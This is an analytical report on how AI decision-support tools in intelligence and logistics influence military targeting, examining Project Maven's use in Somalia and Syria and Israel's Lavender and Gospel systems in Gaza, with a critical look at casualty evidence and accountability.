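# How logistics and intelligence AI shapes later military targeting and use-of-force decisions

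## How a strike is prepared, and where AI enters before a target is chosen

Armed forces have used computer programs to help make decisions since the 1970s. These programs calculate how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel, keep records of buildings, forecast when an engine will need repair and, more recently, search drone video for vehicles. Each is a decision-support system, meaning software that describes, predicts or recommends to inform a human decision but does not itself apply force. Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has switched them on. But an attack on a building follows a long period of staff work, and staff can use decision-support systems in nearly all of it.

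Officers organise that work as a targeting cycle, the repeated sequence of setting objectives, developing targets, carrying out attacks and assessing results. National doctrines divide the cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several published doctrines into four phases. An imaginary building can illustrate them.

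### One warehouse, four phases

Suppose a satellite photographs a warehouse beside a railway siding, on the edge of a town in a country at war with a NATO member.

The first phase sets the goals. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, authority passes from the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, through the alliance's supreme commander in Europe to commanders as far down as is reasonable. A commander might set the objective of cutting off the enemy's artillery ammunition. That makes ammunition stores a higher priority than radio masts, though nobody has yet decided anything about the warehouse. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that AI support for decisions at this level was still largely aspirational, though AI-run wargames might influence the goals indirectly.

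Most of the work happens in the second phase. Analysts identify the warehouse, determine its location, and record its function, significance and description. Those are the five standards of what NATO calls basic target development, and the details go into a database. A member nation or a subordinate command can then submit the warehouse to the candidate target list, which holds entries that staff have not yet validated. More intelligence work follows to establish what the warehouse does for the enemy. If staff validate the entry, it can move to the joint target list or the restricted target list, and someone may then nominate it for attack. Planners also consult the no-strike list, a database of protected places they must not attack, such as schools and hospitals.

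The same phase includes weaponeering, which means working out which weapon, and how many, will produce a desired effect on a target. It also includes a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the harm an attack will do to civilians and civilian objects. If the warehouse also stores the town's grain, it counts as a dual-use facility. Commanders must first decide whether it is a military objective and, if so, whether the expected civilian harm would be out of proportion to the military advantage. NATO asks them to decide the first question in good faith, on the information available at the time. That standard is fair because commanders cannot know everything, but it also means that whoever supplies the information influences the legal answer.

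In the third phase, an authorized commander approves the strike after a legal assessment, which NATO requires before any engagement. A crew then finds the warehouse, confirms that it is the one in the file, and releases the weapon. The US military makes the commander's approval more prominent than SIPRI's scheme does. In the targeting course of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, capabilities analysis is the third of six phases and the commander's decision is the fourth.

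In the fourth phase, analysts assess the result. They compare images from before and after the attack, judge whether it achieved its purpose, and either recommend a second strike or close the file. Photographs of a collapsed roof show that the weapon worked, but they may not show whether the building held shells.

In practice, the phases overlap and can run backwards, as Blanchard and Bruun point out. Force is used in phase three, but the decision to use it can begin in any of the first three phases. NATO tells its staffs to start preparing in peacetime because detailed target analysis takes so long. The warehouse may therefore have been in a database for years before any commander had an objective that made it relevant. Intelligence personnel do most of this work. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, quote an estimate by the targeting scholar Merel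 Ekelhof that they perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

### Tools that describe, predict or recommend

Decision-support systems can describe, predict or recommend, and one program may do all three or only one. For example, a system describes when it filters drone footage and flags the frames that contain lorries, predicts when it forecasts where enemy troops will move next, and recommends when it nominates a warehouse as a target or proposes a plan for attacking it. Nadibaidze and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark, use almost the same division, but they are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the person who uses it, which they do not take for granted.

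The older tools followed fixed rules. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed returns the same figure every time for the same inputs, and anyone who doubts it can redo the calculation. Machine-learning systems extract patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output. An analyst who doubts such a system's label for the warehouse has to re-examine the photographs.

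SIPRI compares decision-support systems with autonomous weapons by how their mistakes lead to injury. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, so the path to harm is direct. A decision-support system can make the same mistake, but it hurts nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call this path indirect and conclude that the two kinds of system need different safeguards. Designers of autonomous weapons try to limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and to give operators a way to stop it. A support tool's safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what it shows them, and therefore on human-machine interaction, which is how people receive, interpret, check and act on a system's output.

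The distinction is useful but not firm. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system decides. Which side of the line it falls on therefore depends on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun also acknowledge that an operator who approves every recommendation without thought has effectively turned a support tool into an autonomous weapon. They wrote for diplomats deciding whether such tools need separate negotiations, and a rough line may be good enough for that purpose.

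The indirect path has a built-in safeguard, because a person accepts or rejects the software's output. This works for false alarms, but omissions are harder to catch. If the software fails to flag the families sheltering in the warehouse, for example, there is no output to reject, and the person would have to go looking for what is missing. Blanchard and Bruun list incomplete information among the dangers, but they add that a support tool is supposed to leave things out, since its purpose is to reduce a confusing battlefield to a few relevant features. Some harmful omissions will therefore come from a tool that is working as its designers intended.

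### Where "upstream" stops

*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the fullest inventory of military work that AI might assist before anyone attacks a target. It lists 18 "upstream" tasks in four areas, compiled from the literature, interviews and an expert workshop. Upstream tasks, such as fusing intelligence or planning supply, precede the "downstream" tasks of selecting and engaging a target.

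| Area | Upstream tasks | An AI use that experts considered feasible in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control (8 tasks) | Target analysis; choice of weapons and weaponeering; weapon effects; protection of civilians and collateral damage; mission plan; contingencies; battlefield manoeuvre; impact of the campaign | Recommending a weapon from data on the target and its surroundings |
| Information management (7 tasks) | Cleaning and fusing surveillance data; analysing it; comparing own and enemy capabilities; studying the environment; summarising; passing information along the chain of command; securing it | Recognising objects in large volumes of imagery |
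| Logistics (2 tasks) | Supporting a deployment; monitoring the condition of people and equipment | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance |
| Training (1 task) | Training and simulation | Estimating losses in a simulated operation |

The inventory covers what was technically possible, whether or not any army had adopted it. It also separates capabilities that already existed from those experts expected by 2035, and that division is now out of date. In 2023 the experts could not agree whether software could already write reports automatically and extract key information from data. Language models now do both routinely in office work.

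The more lasting problem is where Grand-Clément draws the boundary of her subject. She excludes target selection, yet the first task on her list is target analysis, which she describes as identifying the most relevant targets. The list also includes weaponeering and collateral damage estimates. She refers to a common six-step description of targeting (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and excludes only the last two steps. On that reading, nearly everything that happened to the warehouse in phase two was upstream, including the work that made it a target.

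In their SIPRI study, by contrast, Blanchard and Bruun acknowledge that armed forces use decision-support systems for supply chains and maintenance, but they concentrate on targeting, which they regard as the high-risk application. Yet one of the ways they say AI can assist an attack in progress is by showing which weapons are available, and that depends on earlier deliveries and aircraft maintenance.

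Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, offer a third arrangement. They separate tools that process intelligence from tools that nominate targets, and place maintenance further back, among supporting functions. They argue on moral grounds that intelligence software may take over some analytical work without displacing human judgement about whom to kill, whereas a nominating tool lets people hand off that judgement. They concede in a footnote that both kinds of tool can make the same mistakes, with the same severity, and that only the significance of the output differs. This matters for the warehouse because if an intelligence tool has wrongly labelled it an ammunition store, even a flawless nominating tool will nominate it.

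It seems better to define "upstream" by how work relates to a decision than by a list of tasks, which is unlikely to settle where the boundary belongs. Work is upstream of a decision when the person deciding takes its results as given. A maintenance forecast is then upstream of some strikes and irrelevant to most. Nadibaidze and colleagues reason in much this way when they write of a "cascading effect" from logistics and intelligence tools on later decisions to use force. A cascade is an error, omission or priority that is introduced at one stage, then accepted and acted on at later ones.

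### Four routes to the strike

Software used early in the process can affect a later decision by changing what people see. Analysts have more images than they have time to review, so software that sorts the images also influences which ones they look at. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a tool for ranking targets influences which potential targets its users notice. For example, a filter tuned to night-time lorry traffic puts images of the warehouse at the top of the pile and images of a depot that loads by day at the bottom.

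A second route is through what the database records as true. The label "ammunition store" starts as a person's or a program's judgement, with some degree of doubt. Once it is entered, the weaponeer, the lawyer and the commander can all rely on it without repeating the work behind it. If the army empties the warehouse and a food charity moves in, the entry stays the same until someone corrects it. Several checks that rely on the same record give less protection than the same number of independent checks, because any error in the record affects them all.

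AI used in logistics can affect which options are practicable in a strike even when it makes no errors. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on American policy by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined case in which a target is about to move and an analyst asks the software for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The one munition available has a larger blast radius. The system reports this and revises its collateral damage estimate, and the officers weigh the added danger to bystanders against the chance that the target escapes. Everything works as it should, but the person or software that scheduled and loaded those aircraft had already ruled out a smaller bomb. A supply tool can also reduce harm by making smaller bombs available, which gives the commander a less destructive option that would otherwise not exist.

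The last route is speed. Grand-Clément describes how faster analysis upstream can hasten the selection and engagement of targets downstream. If software identifies forty candidate buildings a day where analysts used to identify four, the same lawyer has a tenth of the time to review each. Blanchard and Bruun connect speed with civilian harm because more attacks may then follow in quick succession, or happen before better information arrives. Haste also gives reviewers less chance to notice two tendencies that experiments have found in how people treat a machine's advice. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or missing what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

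All four routes are plausible given how staffs work, but the general surveys cannot establish how often any of them changes the outcome of a real strike. Blanchard and Bruun relied on earlier research, published literature and consultations with experts. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed public reports and acknowledge that outsiders can rarely establish what part a given tool played in a given attack.

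### Whether the human still decides

On one view, none of this changes who is responsible. The user of a support tool interprets its output, may ignore it, and makes the particular decision to attack, which is how Blanchard and Bruun distinguish such tools from autonomous weapons. Commanders have always depended on the work of others, and fuller information presumably helps them choose well. Grand-Clément's experts expected AI to help by sorting more data than people can, and hoped this would improve situational awareness and reduce unintended consequences.

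Rosen and Anderson-Samways take the opposite view, arguing that the tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The person who formally authorises force chooses from options, and relies on facts, that the system has already arranged. *AI Enabled Decisions*, an essay published by E-International Relations, argues more generally that a decision is the output of a process, so anyone who changes the process changes the decision. On this account, asking only whether a human made the final choice overlooks what shaped that choice earlier.

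Both sides accept that a commander can refuse and that someone else drew up the choices. Human staffs fix options and facts too. American land forces already write down in advance the moments at which a commander will have to decide and the courses of action open at each, a practice the military sociologist Anthony King has criticised as inflexible. If software makes a difference, it must be because its work is harder to question than a staff officer's, which could well be the case. A commander can ask a major why she believes the warehouse holds shells, but a system that cannot explain its result is, as Grand-Clément's experts noted, harder to contest and invites either distrust or overreliance. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether the people approving strikes have the time and access to check the evidence behind the output, and whether they habitually do so, which could in principle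 be observed.

Institutions may be least inclined to provide for such checking where the work looks harmless. Grand-Clément warns that handing over even tasks considered "low risk", such as classifying or summarising data, could have unforeseen effects on whether and how forces use weapons. She asks who decides that a task is low risk, and suspects that the judgement rests largely on the task's distance from the weapon. AI is less visible in upstream work, so it may arouse less controversy there and be easier to adopt. Rosen and Anderson-Samways find that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the software that analyses intelligence or ranks options. States have also not settled how far Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of any new weapon, means or method of warfare,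 applies to tools that only inform a decision.

Grand-Clément is more sceptical about the fear that AI will drive operations faster than people can follow. She answers that unless humans leave the process, they still set its tempo through their part in observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the four steps in American air force colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions. Her experts added that a deliberate strike planned over days differs from a fight in progress. She is right that no program obliges a headquarters to attack sooner, but the people who set the pace may not be the people who do the checking. An analyst with forty buildings in the queue depends on a commander to order an hour's review for each. Speed is also a main reason armed forces want these tools, so the commander has a motive not to give that order.

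## Project Maven's analysis of drone video in Somalia

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's response, complained in *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (Government Executive, 2017) that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on the routine chores of watching it. Analysts typically typed anything of interest into a spreadsheet. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson, who conducted hundreds of interviews for a book on what followed, describes five people who stared at drone footage all day and still missed a lot of what was in it.

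In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a team under the Pentagon's intelligence office, later known as Project Maven, to automate some of the analysis of drone video. Breaking Defense (2017) reassured readers that the AI would not be able to launch weapons. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes a demonstration that Work saw before setting up the team. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, had paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared.

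### Boxes on a screen

The technique is called computer vision. People label objects by hand in a large set of images, perhaps 10,000 for a single algorithm, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book. Training adjusts a neural network until its output matches those labels, and the network can then mark similar objects in new footage. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor said that Maven would begin with 38 classes of object and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

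That was a fair description of Maven's first programs, which drew marks over a video feed and were not connected to a weapon, but it was less candid about the plan. According to Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she recalls Work telling her that he had always been pursuing autonomy. One form of it, which he called "autonomy at rest", was software that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons. The later Maven Smart System came much closer to that than the first programs did.

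### A trial at Baledogle

Work wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017, and in December the team delivered it to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia. American special forces there were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. Manson told Hendrix that the Maven team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would not upset many people, and partly because someone on the team knew a commander.

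The software worked badly. It assessed each video frame separately, so an object's label would disappear when the algorithm missed the object in one frame, then return. It also labelled far too many things and made obvious mistakes, such as identifying clouds as flying school buses. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. The special operators disconnected it, and Manson, quoted by Kraus, writes that it "may as well have been in a closet".

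Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit among them and tune the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box, which leaves him visible, or a blob, which can cover an object on his shoulder that may be a weapon. During a live raid, the software finally flagged someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, and some of the doubters within Maven began to change their minds.

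Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Manson also reports that the first models' accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since Maven first trained its models on thousands of hours of Somali footage. Terrain mattered, as models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. "Accuracy" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean the share of labels that are correct or the share of real objects that get a label. Analysts waste time on false alarms when the first is low, and people go undetected when the second is low.

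An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from Maven's military users and called the project a "frankly incredible success". That is hard to reconcile with the program's first users having unplugged it, but the article was about the fight against Islamic State, where analysts may have been happier with it.

### From a label to a missile

Before a box on a screen can lead to an attack, an analyst must notice it, judge what the object is and tell the strike cell, the team that watches a target and carries out the attack. The cell must accept the information, and a commander must authorize the strike.

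The Pentagon's investigation of a drone strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 gives a rare view of how such a cell works. The Intercept, an American news site, obtained the file, and the Pulitzer Center (2023) carries its account. The cell was watching a Toyota pickup and logged every "adult male" who got in or out. Its members argued over whether the truck held four or five people. Somali officials later put the number at seven, including Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, whom the Americans had taken for a single adult male. After the first attack, Luul ran from the wreck carrying Mariam. The cell saw one "survivor" and fired again, and the missile killed them both. The next day, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians.

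The investigator called time "the biggest factor" in the mistake and found that some of the team had no experience of analysing drone video. These were human errors, and since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven was in use that day. The file still shows how much can depend on one early judgement. The cell watched the mother and child board the truck but misread what it saw, and nobody corrected the mistake before the second attack, just as a wrong label from a program could go uncorrected.

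The clearest case of a Maven detection leading to an attack comes from Syria. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been going home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

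Published accounts describe nothing between the detection and the order, so it is unclear what else the commander knew. But if Maven's output was only that a vehicle was present, it was correct, and a more accurate detector would have made no difference to Barakat. Somebody had to decide whether the people inside were hostile, and detecting the vehicle did not help with that decision.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
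|---|---|---|
| Software marks objects in Somali drone video | Manson's interviews with the people involved | Documented |
| Analysts see something they would have missed | The person in the bushes | Documented for one raid |
| Analysts pass a detection to a strike cell, which logs it | The 2018 file shows a cell logging what its own members saw | Inferred for Maven |
| A commander orders an attack after a detection | Barisha, 2019 | Documented in Syria, inferred for Somalia |
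| Without the detection, nobody would have attacked | Human observers had missed the vehicle at Barisha | Inferred |

### The before-and-after comparison

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept jointly published Namir Shabibi's investigation on 18 November 2026. It is the only published attempt to look for Maven's effect in casualty figures from Somalia. Shabibi took the date of Maven's arrival and the details of its performance from Manson's book, and the strike and casualty data from Airwars, which has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. He compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the full article and gives the figures.

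| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The article does not include the Pentagon's side. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven's software, had told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

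Shabibi notes that several other things changed at about the same time. President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", his administration loosened the rules on strikes and let officers lower in the chain of command approve them, and the military relied more on private contractors. Shabibi also concedes that establishing AI's role across a large enough sample is "nigh impossible" because so little is disclosed. The headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is true but suggests more than the article supports.

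### Software or policy?

The larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so reflect a higher death toll per strike.

That higher toll is weaker evidence than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap that wide about one time in four. The death counts are even weaker evidence, because a few very deadly strikes can change them substantially.

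The main question is why strikes increased, and the timing points to policy rather than Maven. Trump made the designation in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and the increase began between the two. Informed Comment (2018) reports no increase until July 2017, with 30 of that year's 32 strikes coming from then on. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* cites Amnesty International, which dates the surge to April and counts 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation and 47 in 2018. The sources count differently, but on these numbers the pace was about five strikes a month in the second half of 2017 and about four a month in 2018, Maven's first full year.

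Yemen is a rough comparison. The administration gave parts of it the same designation, and Informed Comment counted 30 strikes there within a month of the news, long before Maven had reached any battlefield. Civilians in Somalia were also dying under the new rules before the software arrived. The Intercept (2019) reported on Amnesty's investigation of a strike on 12 November 2017 that killed three men who had gone to work in their fields. Amnesty blamed the broadened mandate.

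Accounts differ on how far the rules changed. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of AFRICOM, said in April 2017 that he would keep the Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically", but AFRICOM replied that he had summarized the standards inaccurately. A later review by the Biden administration found that commanders in some countries had reportedly enforced the near-certainty standard only for women and children. An analyst who served in a strike cell in 2018 told The Intercept that giving ground commanders authority to strike made "a massive difference", whatever the written standard.

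Shabibi's comparison therefore covers two years mostly under the old rules and two years entirely under the new ones, so it cannot separate the effect of Maven from the effect of the new rules. A fairer test would start in the spring of 2017 and compare the months under the new rules before Maven with the months after Maven began, but there were only about nine months before Maven, with few strikes in the first of them.

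Maven arrived in December 2017, but people may not have begun using it then. The operators also disconnected it for an unclear length of time, during which it could not have affected the number of deaths. Some of the time counted as "after" Maven may therefore belong in the "before" period.

The civilian death count is also a problem. The two periods together include at least 104 civilian deaths, but an archived page, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a range of 91 to 167 for the entire campaign since 2007, counting only deaths that the US confirmed or for which Airwars graded the reporting as fair. Shabibi probably included more weakly sourced reports, unless Airwars has since revised its records. Official figures can't replace these counts, because the US had confirmed five civilian deaths in that time, and experts told The Intercept (2020) that under the relaxed standards the military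 may have counted more dead civilians as combatants.

This evidence does not rule out that Maven contributed to the increase in strikes. Shabibi points out that a project meant to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle would be expected to lead to more strikes. Policy and software could also have reinforced each other, because looser rules would have let commanders attack more of the people the software helped find. The Somali figures are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with Maven having had no effect, or having saved a few lives while policy led to many more deaths.

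Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a sound reply to people who say it did, but it does not show that Maven caused harm, and the same data could not have shown that Maven prevented any. Still, the burden of proof seems to fall more heavily on Maven's advocates, because they make a definite claim and the military they speak for holds the records that could prove it.

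### The case that better intelligence spares civilians

Advocates argue that many civilians die because someone misreads an image or overlooks a person in it, and that more accurate image-analysis software should prevent some of those deaths. The strike on Luul and Mariam seems to fit this argument well. Tired or inexperienced people, in a hurry, miscounted passengers they had watched climb into a truck. Software that kept an accurate count might have made the cell hesitate. But it would have needed to be better than Maven was in 2018, and a detector that only labels "person" might well have drawn one box around a woman carrying a child.

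Maven's supporters offer mostly anecdotal evidence. *Point, click, destroy* describes the best example, in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst saw a shepherd walking into view. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. When the military later ran Maven on the same video, the system detected the shepherd in less than a second. That speed is a real advantage just before a strike. But the test used a single clip already known to contain a shepherd, so it doesn't show how often Maven would mistake a rock or a goat for a person.

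Other examples are claims about what AI would have prevented. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven had no part in the strike. A member of its team blamed resistance at Google, which had left the project after its employees protested, for delaying software that he believed would have saved the civilians. Another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Both claims could be right, but nobody has shown that either is.

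A firmer example of the benefits of better record-keeping predates Maven. According to Kraus, Palantir's data platform revealed in 2011 that American forces in Afghanistan had raided the same location at least 20 times. A unit that knows this can ask whether the earlier raids found anything before raiding it again.

A Google engineer who opposed the project objected that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this objection is easy to answer because software can spot civilians whom people miss, but he agrees that the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear. One reason is that total civilian deaths can rise even when deaths per strike fall. If better intelligence cut civilian deaths per strike by a quarter while the number of strikes doubled, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

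The consequences of a mistake also depend on how people use a detection. In the shepherd's case, a detection is a reason to hold fire, and a false alarm causes a few seconds' delay or perhaps a lost target. At Barisha, the attack began with a detection, and two people died because of a mistake about who was in the vehicle. The same detector can be used for both purposes. The claim that it protects civilians is strongest when a detection is used to hold fire, but the success that won over doubters in Somalia was finding a hidden person during a raid, which is closer to using a detection to start an attack.

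The military could settle much of this by recording which strikes used Maven and comparing them with strikes conducted without it under the same rules. It has disclosed Maven's use before. After later strikes in Iraq, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets, which Airwars calls the first such public declaration about individual strikes. In Somalia, AFRICOM has acknowledged 106 airstrikes so far in 2026, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, but in 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.

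## Israel's intelligence databases and population tracking in Gaza

Outsiders know more about the software used in Israel's bombing of Gaza than about Maven's use in Somalia, mainly because people who helped choose the targets in Gaza have talked to reporters. The war began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with one of the most intense air campaigns of the century. More than 15,000 Palestinians died in its first two months, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not count civilians and fighters separately.

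Three tools supplied much of the information for the attacks. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined all three and classifies them as data-processing systems, not autonomous weapons.

| Tool | Output | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A score for each person's suspected membership of an armed group | Whom to treat as a militant |
| The Gospel | Suggested buildings and other structures | What to investigate and attack |
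| Evacuation monitoring | The estimated share of residents still present in each of 620 blocks | Where to attack, with which weapons, and how many civilians to expect there |

### Scoring people and proposing buildings

In a 2023 lecture, an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning program that had helped find militants in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the program was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The program learns which characteristics are shared by people Israeli intelligence already considers militants, then rates other people by how closely they resemble them. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, reports that almost everyone in Gaza had a score from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above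 it becomes a potential target.

This method is called positive-unlabeled learning. The known militants are the "positives" and everybody else is unlabeled. The method is practical because nobody has to compile a list of confirmed civilians. But when the program flags an unlabeled person, the training data doesn't show whether he is an undiscovered militant or a civilian who behaves like one, so somebody has to investigate him to find out.

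A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, lists signs that might raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. Sariel does not name Lavender, and outsiders cannot confirm that the system used these signs. If it did, the war would have made them much less informative. On 13 October Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and Gazans were losing phones and passing them on, so a civilian could easily have shown the signs of moving often and changing phones.

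The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, cross-references phone conversations, satellite images, mobile signals and other sources to suggest structures that may be connected to an armed group. The IDF first used it in a 2021 operation in Gaza. Sylvia (2025) notes that Fire Factory, a program for planning airstrikes, was first used in combat in the same operation. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that Israel had at times found 50 targets a year in Gaza and that AI had raised this to 100 a day. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) quotes a member of Kochavi's targeting division who said that staff worked from a checklist and felt judged by how many targets they produced.

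A suggestion from the Gospel can be correct and still lead to a very destructive attack. Former intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the military attacked some high-rises to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas, and that planners could always find a floor with some link to the group. If Hamas did have an office on the tenth floor, the software identified it correctly, and people then decided that the office justified bringing down the tower.

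### A database or a list of targets?

The IDF denies that any of this software picks targets. In a statement published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, it describes the Gospel as a tool that directs an analyst's research and Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups (IDF, 2024). It says Lavender "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Under IDF procedures, a trained analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

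Six Israeli intelligence officers gave +972 Magazine a very different account. They said that Lavender was an auxiliary tool for the first two weeks of the war, and that the army then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had flagged someone. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was for an officer to listen to the target's voice on the phone and confirm that it was male, because Hamas's military wing has no women. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and handled dozens a day. Civilian harm was estimated after this review.

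The IDF statement is good evidence of what the rules require but weak evidence of what staff did under pressure, since it gives no figures for how long analysts spent on a suggestion or how many they rejected. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine could describe what they did, but they are anonymous, and six people are too few to show how common a practice was across hundreds of intelligence staff. Their accounts also conflict in places. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others dated the approval of Lavender's lists to about the end of that period and said that the bombing grew afterwards. They may have served in different units, or some may have misremembered.

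A larger investigation helps reconcile the two accounts. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in The New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen people described databases, Lavender among them, that held the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants, which is close to the IDF's description. But at least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, three officers said, being listed in Lavender was enough.

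The IDF replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's earlier statement to The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database". That is probably true, but a unit can still use a database as a target list by treating its entries as proof. Some units seem to have done this and others not. Nobody outside the military knows what proportion did, although the IDF could estimate it by counting how often analysts rejected people whom Lavender had flagged.

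### What the 10 percent error rate measured

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of the time. These figures describe different things, so multiplying them to estimate that 3,700 people were wrongly flagged may not be valid.

The figure of 37,000 was a peak, and B. said that the number "changed all the time" as officers moved the threshold. The 10 percent error rate came from a single check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found the program right about 90 percent of the time. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error would put the true error rate between about 7 and 13 percent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people out of 37,000. The estimate for the 37,000 holds only if the threshold was the same at the peak as when the sample was taken.

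There is some reason to doubt that 90 percent of Lavender's flags were correct when they peaked at 37,000. That would mean it had correctly identified 33,300 militants, but in 2023 Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered, could account for the difference, and the estimate may have been too low. If these don't explain the difference, more than a tenth of the flags at the peak must have been wrong.

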